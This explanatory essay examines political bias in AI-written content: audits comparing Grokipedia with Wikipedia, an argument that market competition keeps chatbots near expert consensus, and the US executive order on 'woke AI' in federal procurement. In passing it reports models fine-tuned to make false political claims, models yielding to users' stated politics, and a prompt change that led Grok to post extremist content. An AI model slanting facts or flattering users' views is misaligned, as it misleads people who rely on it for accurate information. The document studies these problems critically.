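In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk has promoted it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he calls "Wokepedia". Grokipedia is useful evidence because anyone can compare its articles with Wikipedia's on the same subjects.

In March 2026, Vlahos and colleagues collected articles on 1,394 government members from around the world. They used ratings by political scientists to place each politician's party on nine dimensions of ideology. Four language models then classified each article as neutral, biased in favour of the politician or biased against them. The table gives the share of articles that each model classified as neutral.

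| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

Every judge, including Grok, rated Wikipedia neutral more often than the other encyclopedia. The judges differed from one another far more than the two encyclopedias did, so the absolute percentages mean little. The researchers used a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When 100 pairs were rated again without the definition, 86% of the ratings did not change. The researchers haven't yet compared the ratings with those of human readers.

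Articles about politicians were more often favourable than critical in both encyclopedias, but how favourable they were depended more on ideology in Grokipedia. On a scale from −2 (strongly biased against) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), Grokipedia's articles scored 0.22 points higher when a politician's party was one standard deviation further right on economics. Wikipedia's articles showed no significant effect of economic position. Support for LGBT equality went with slightly less favourable articles on Grokipedia (−0.10) and slightly more favourable ones on Wikipedia (+0.08).

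In the study, ideology explains 22% of the variation in ratings for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia. The difference is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the statistical model also includes terms for the four judges, and Claude's leniency or severity counts towards both figures.

Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, found a different pattern in biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's biographies read as if they had a more conservative author than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. On both sites, the author seemed more conservative when the politician had a more conservative voting record, but this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians read as further left, and those of the most conservative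 as further right. Biographies of Republicans whose races had attracted money from Musk's political action committee showed no extra slant.

Posztos did not find that every biography shifted the same way, as would be expected from a writer with a simple Republican bias. One possible explanation is that Grok relies on politicians' own websites and supporters and echoes their language. That would fit Vlahos and colleagues' economic result for right-wing politicians, but not the less favourable treatment of social liberals. However, one study measured how flattering an article is and the other how its author seems to lean, and only one was limited to the United States.

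Neither audit counted false statements. Earlier studies that Vlahos and colleagues review found worse citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, especially on political and controversial subjects, but they examined the first version, whose articles were more than twice as long. Nobody knows whether the slant comes from Grok's weights or from xAI's instructions for writing articles, and Vlahos and colleagues leave that question open.

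### Whether competition rewards accuracy

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks commercial pressure explains why Grok has stayed closer to expert opinion than Musk seems to want. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the argument to Williams's essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", published on the blog Conspicuous Cognition on 3 March 2026. Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that language models move it back because their answers are "heavily skewed towards expert opinion".

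The argument starts from incentives, as the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya summarises it. Someone who posts falsehoods to admirers on X faces few consequences. A company that sells a chatbot needs customers from every political camp and many countries, who use it for work, health and study and will leave if it gives them unreliable information. Williams adds that it is technically very hard to build a system that is trustworthy across a vast range of topics and also spreads conspiracy theories and quack science. In July 2025, for example, an attempt to make Grok less politically correct produced extremist posts that embarrassed the company within days.

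The technical claim is the weaker part, because it seems a model can be broadly reliable and still make a few politically useful errors. Graham and colleagues' partisan copies of GPT-4.1 kept their arithmetic scores while making false political claims, and Chinese models compete with the best in the world at coding while misstating parts of Chinese history. The July incident involved a prompt, so it doesn't show what happens when a company carefully trains a model to make a few false claims.

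The incentive claim has a similar problem, because customers can't punish errors they don't notice. Suppose a user asks a chatbot 1,000 questions in a year and gets 100 wrong answers (the numbers are invented). Only 20 of the questions are about disputed political facts. If a slant raises the error rate on those from 10% to 40%, the user gets 106 wrong answers instead of 100. A programmer quickly finds out that code doesn't run, but someone who reads a wrong figure for crimes by immigrants may never learn that it's wrong, particularly if it confirms what they already believed.

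Some buyers may also prefer a model that agrees with them. AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus* raises the objection that models give way when users push back, and Törnberg and Schimmel found that users could move a model's answers towards their own politics just by stating them. In Renault and colleagues' data, the market is already dividing by party, with Republicans turning to Grok and Democrats to Perplexity. In their survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from both bots made people's beliefs more accurate, but reactions to Grok's fact-checks split by party when participants knew which bot had written them.

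However, Republicans kept asking Grok to fact-check posts while it was marking Republican posts inaccurate more often. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* quotes earlier work by the same team that found "growing bi-partisan demand" for such checks. People who tag Grok under an opponent's post may care more about winning the argument than getting information, but a bot that always took the asker's side would be useless for that, because the opponent could ask it too. Public replies on X probably create more pressure for consistency than private conversations do.

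The argument also assumes that the owner puts revenue first. Musk has money and strong political views, and could decide to accept losing some customers to advance those views. Williams concedes that the present situation may be temporary but doubts that Musk will succeed in changing it.

Even if competition keeps models close to expert opinion, it may not keep them close to the truth. Williams acknowledges that experts can be wrong, and that Walter Lippmann's century-old plan for bureaus of experts to inform the public, which Hvylya uses as a comparison, risks a loss of diversity. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, welcomes a return to expertise but would rather trust human institutions to provide it.

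### The US government's definition

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when users want facts or analysis. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This reasonably describes truthfulness and adds some calibration, and existing methods could test most of it.

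"Ideological neutrality" is harder to define. The order requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas", and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A political lean that comes from pretraining text, or from neutral fine-tuning of the kind Kamal and colleagues studied, is not obviously a violation, because nobody intended it. An openly partisan model might also comply if its developer disclosed the slant.

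The Office of Management and Budget issued the implementing guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on 11 December 2025, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, documentation such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including information about training, system prompts and bias test results. Vendors generally don't have to hand over model weights. Under the order, a vendor that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and be charged for removing the model.

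Unlike the Chinese standards, the American guidance sets no pass mark, so a vendor mainly has to provide documentation. This avoids an official list of correct political answers, which would conflict with the goal of neutrality. But an agency could also accept a well-documented model that gets contested facts wrong.

Critics disagree about whether the rule is too strong or too weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in August 2025 that the order uses government contracts to push companies towards the administration's ideology, and that it could make models less accurate by discouraging work to reduce bias. The order names only a left-wing "dogma", which supports this reading. A cautious company will worry more about answers that offend the current government than about errors that please it.

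The order's focus on intent is a weakness for those who want left-leaning models out of government. Most leading models lean left on standard tests, but their developers can honestly say they did not intend this. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained on facts leaned left, which makes the problem worse because moving a model to the centre could, in principle, make it somewhat less truthful. The order has no rule for choosing between its principles if they conflict.

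Grok was an early test of how strictly the government would apply its own definition. In August 2025, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups urged the Office of Management and Budget to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that Grok's record violated the order. In September, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced a deal offering Grok at 42 cents per agency for 18 months. In March 2026, the GSA proposed a standard AI contract clause that would add the neutrality requirement to its main purchasing schedule.

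Grok 4.7's launch page would be little help to an official deciding in late 2026 whether the model meets the two principles. Convovo's results would give as much reason to question GPT-6.1 Sol's neutrality as Grok's, but they wouldn't prove that either company intended the pattern. An agency could learn more by testing the model on its own balanced set of factual questions, with the prompt and search tools its staff will use, and repeating the test after every update.
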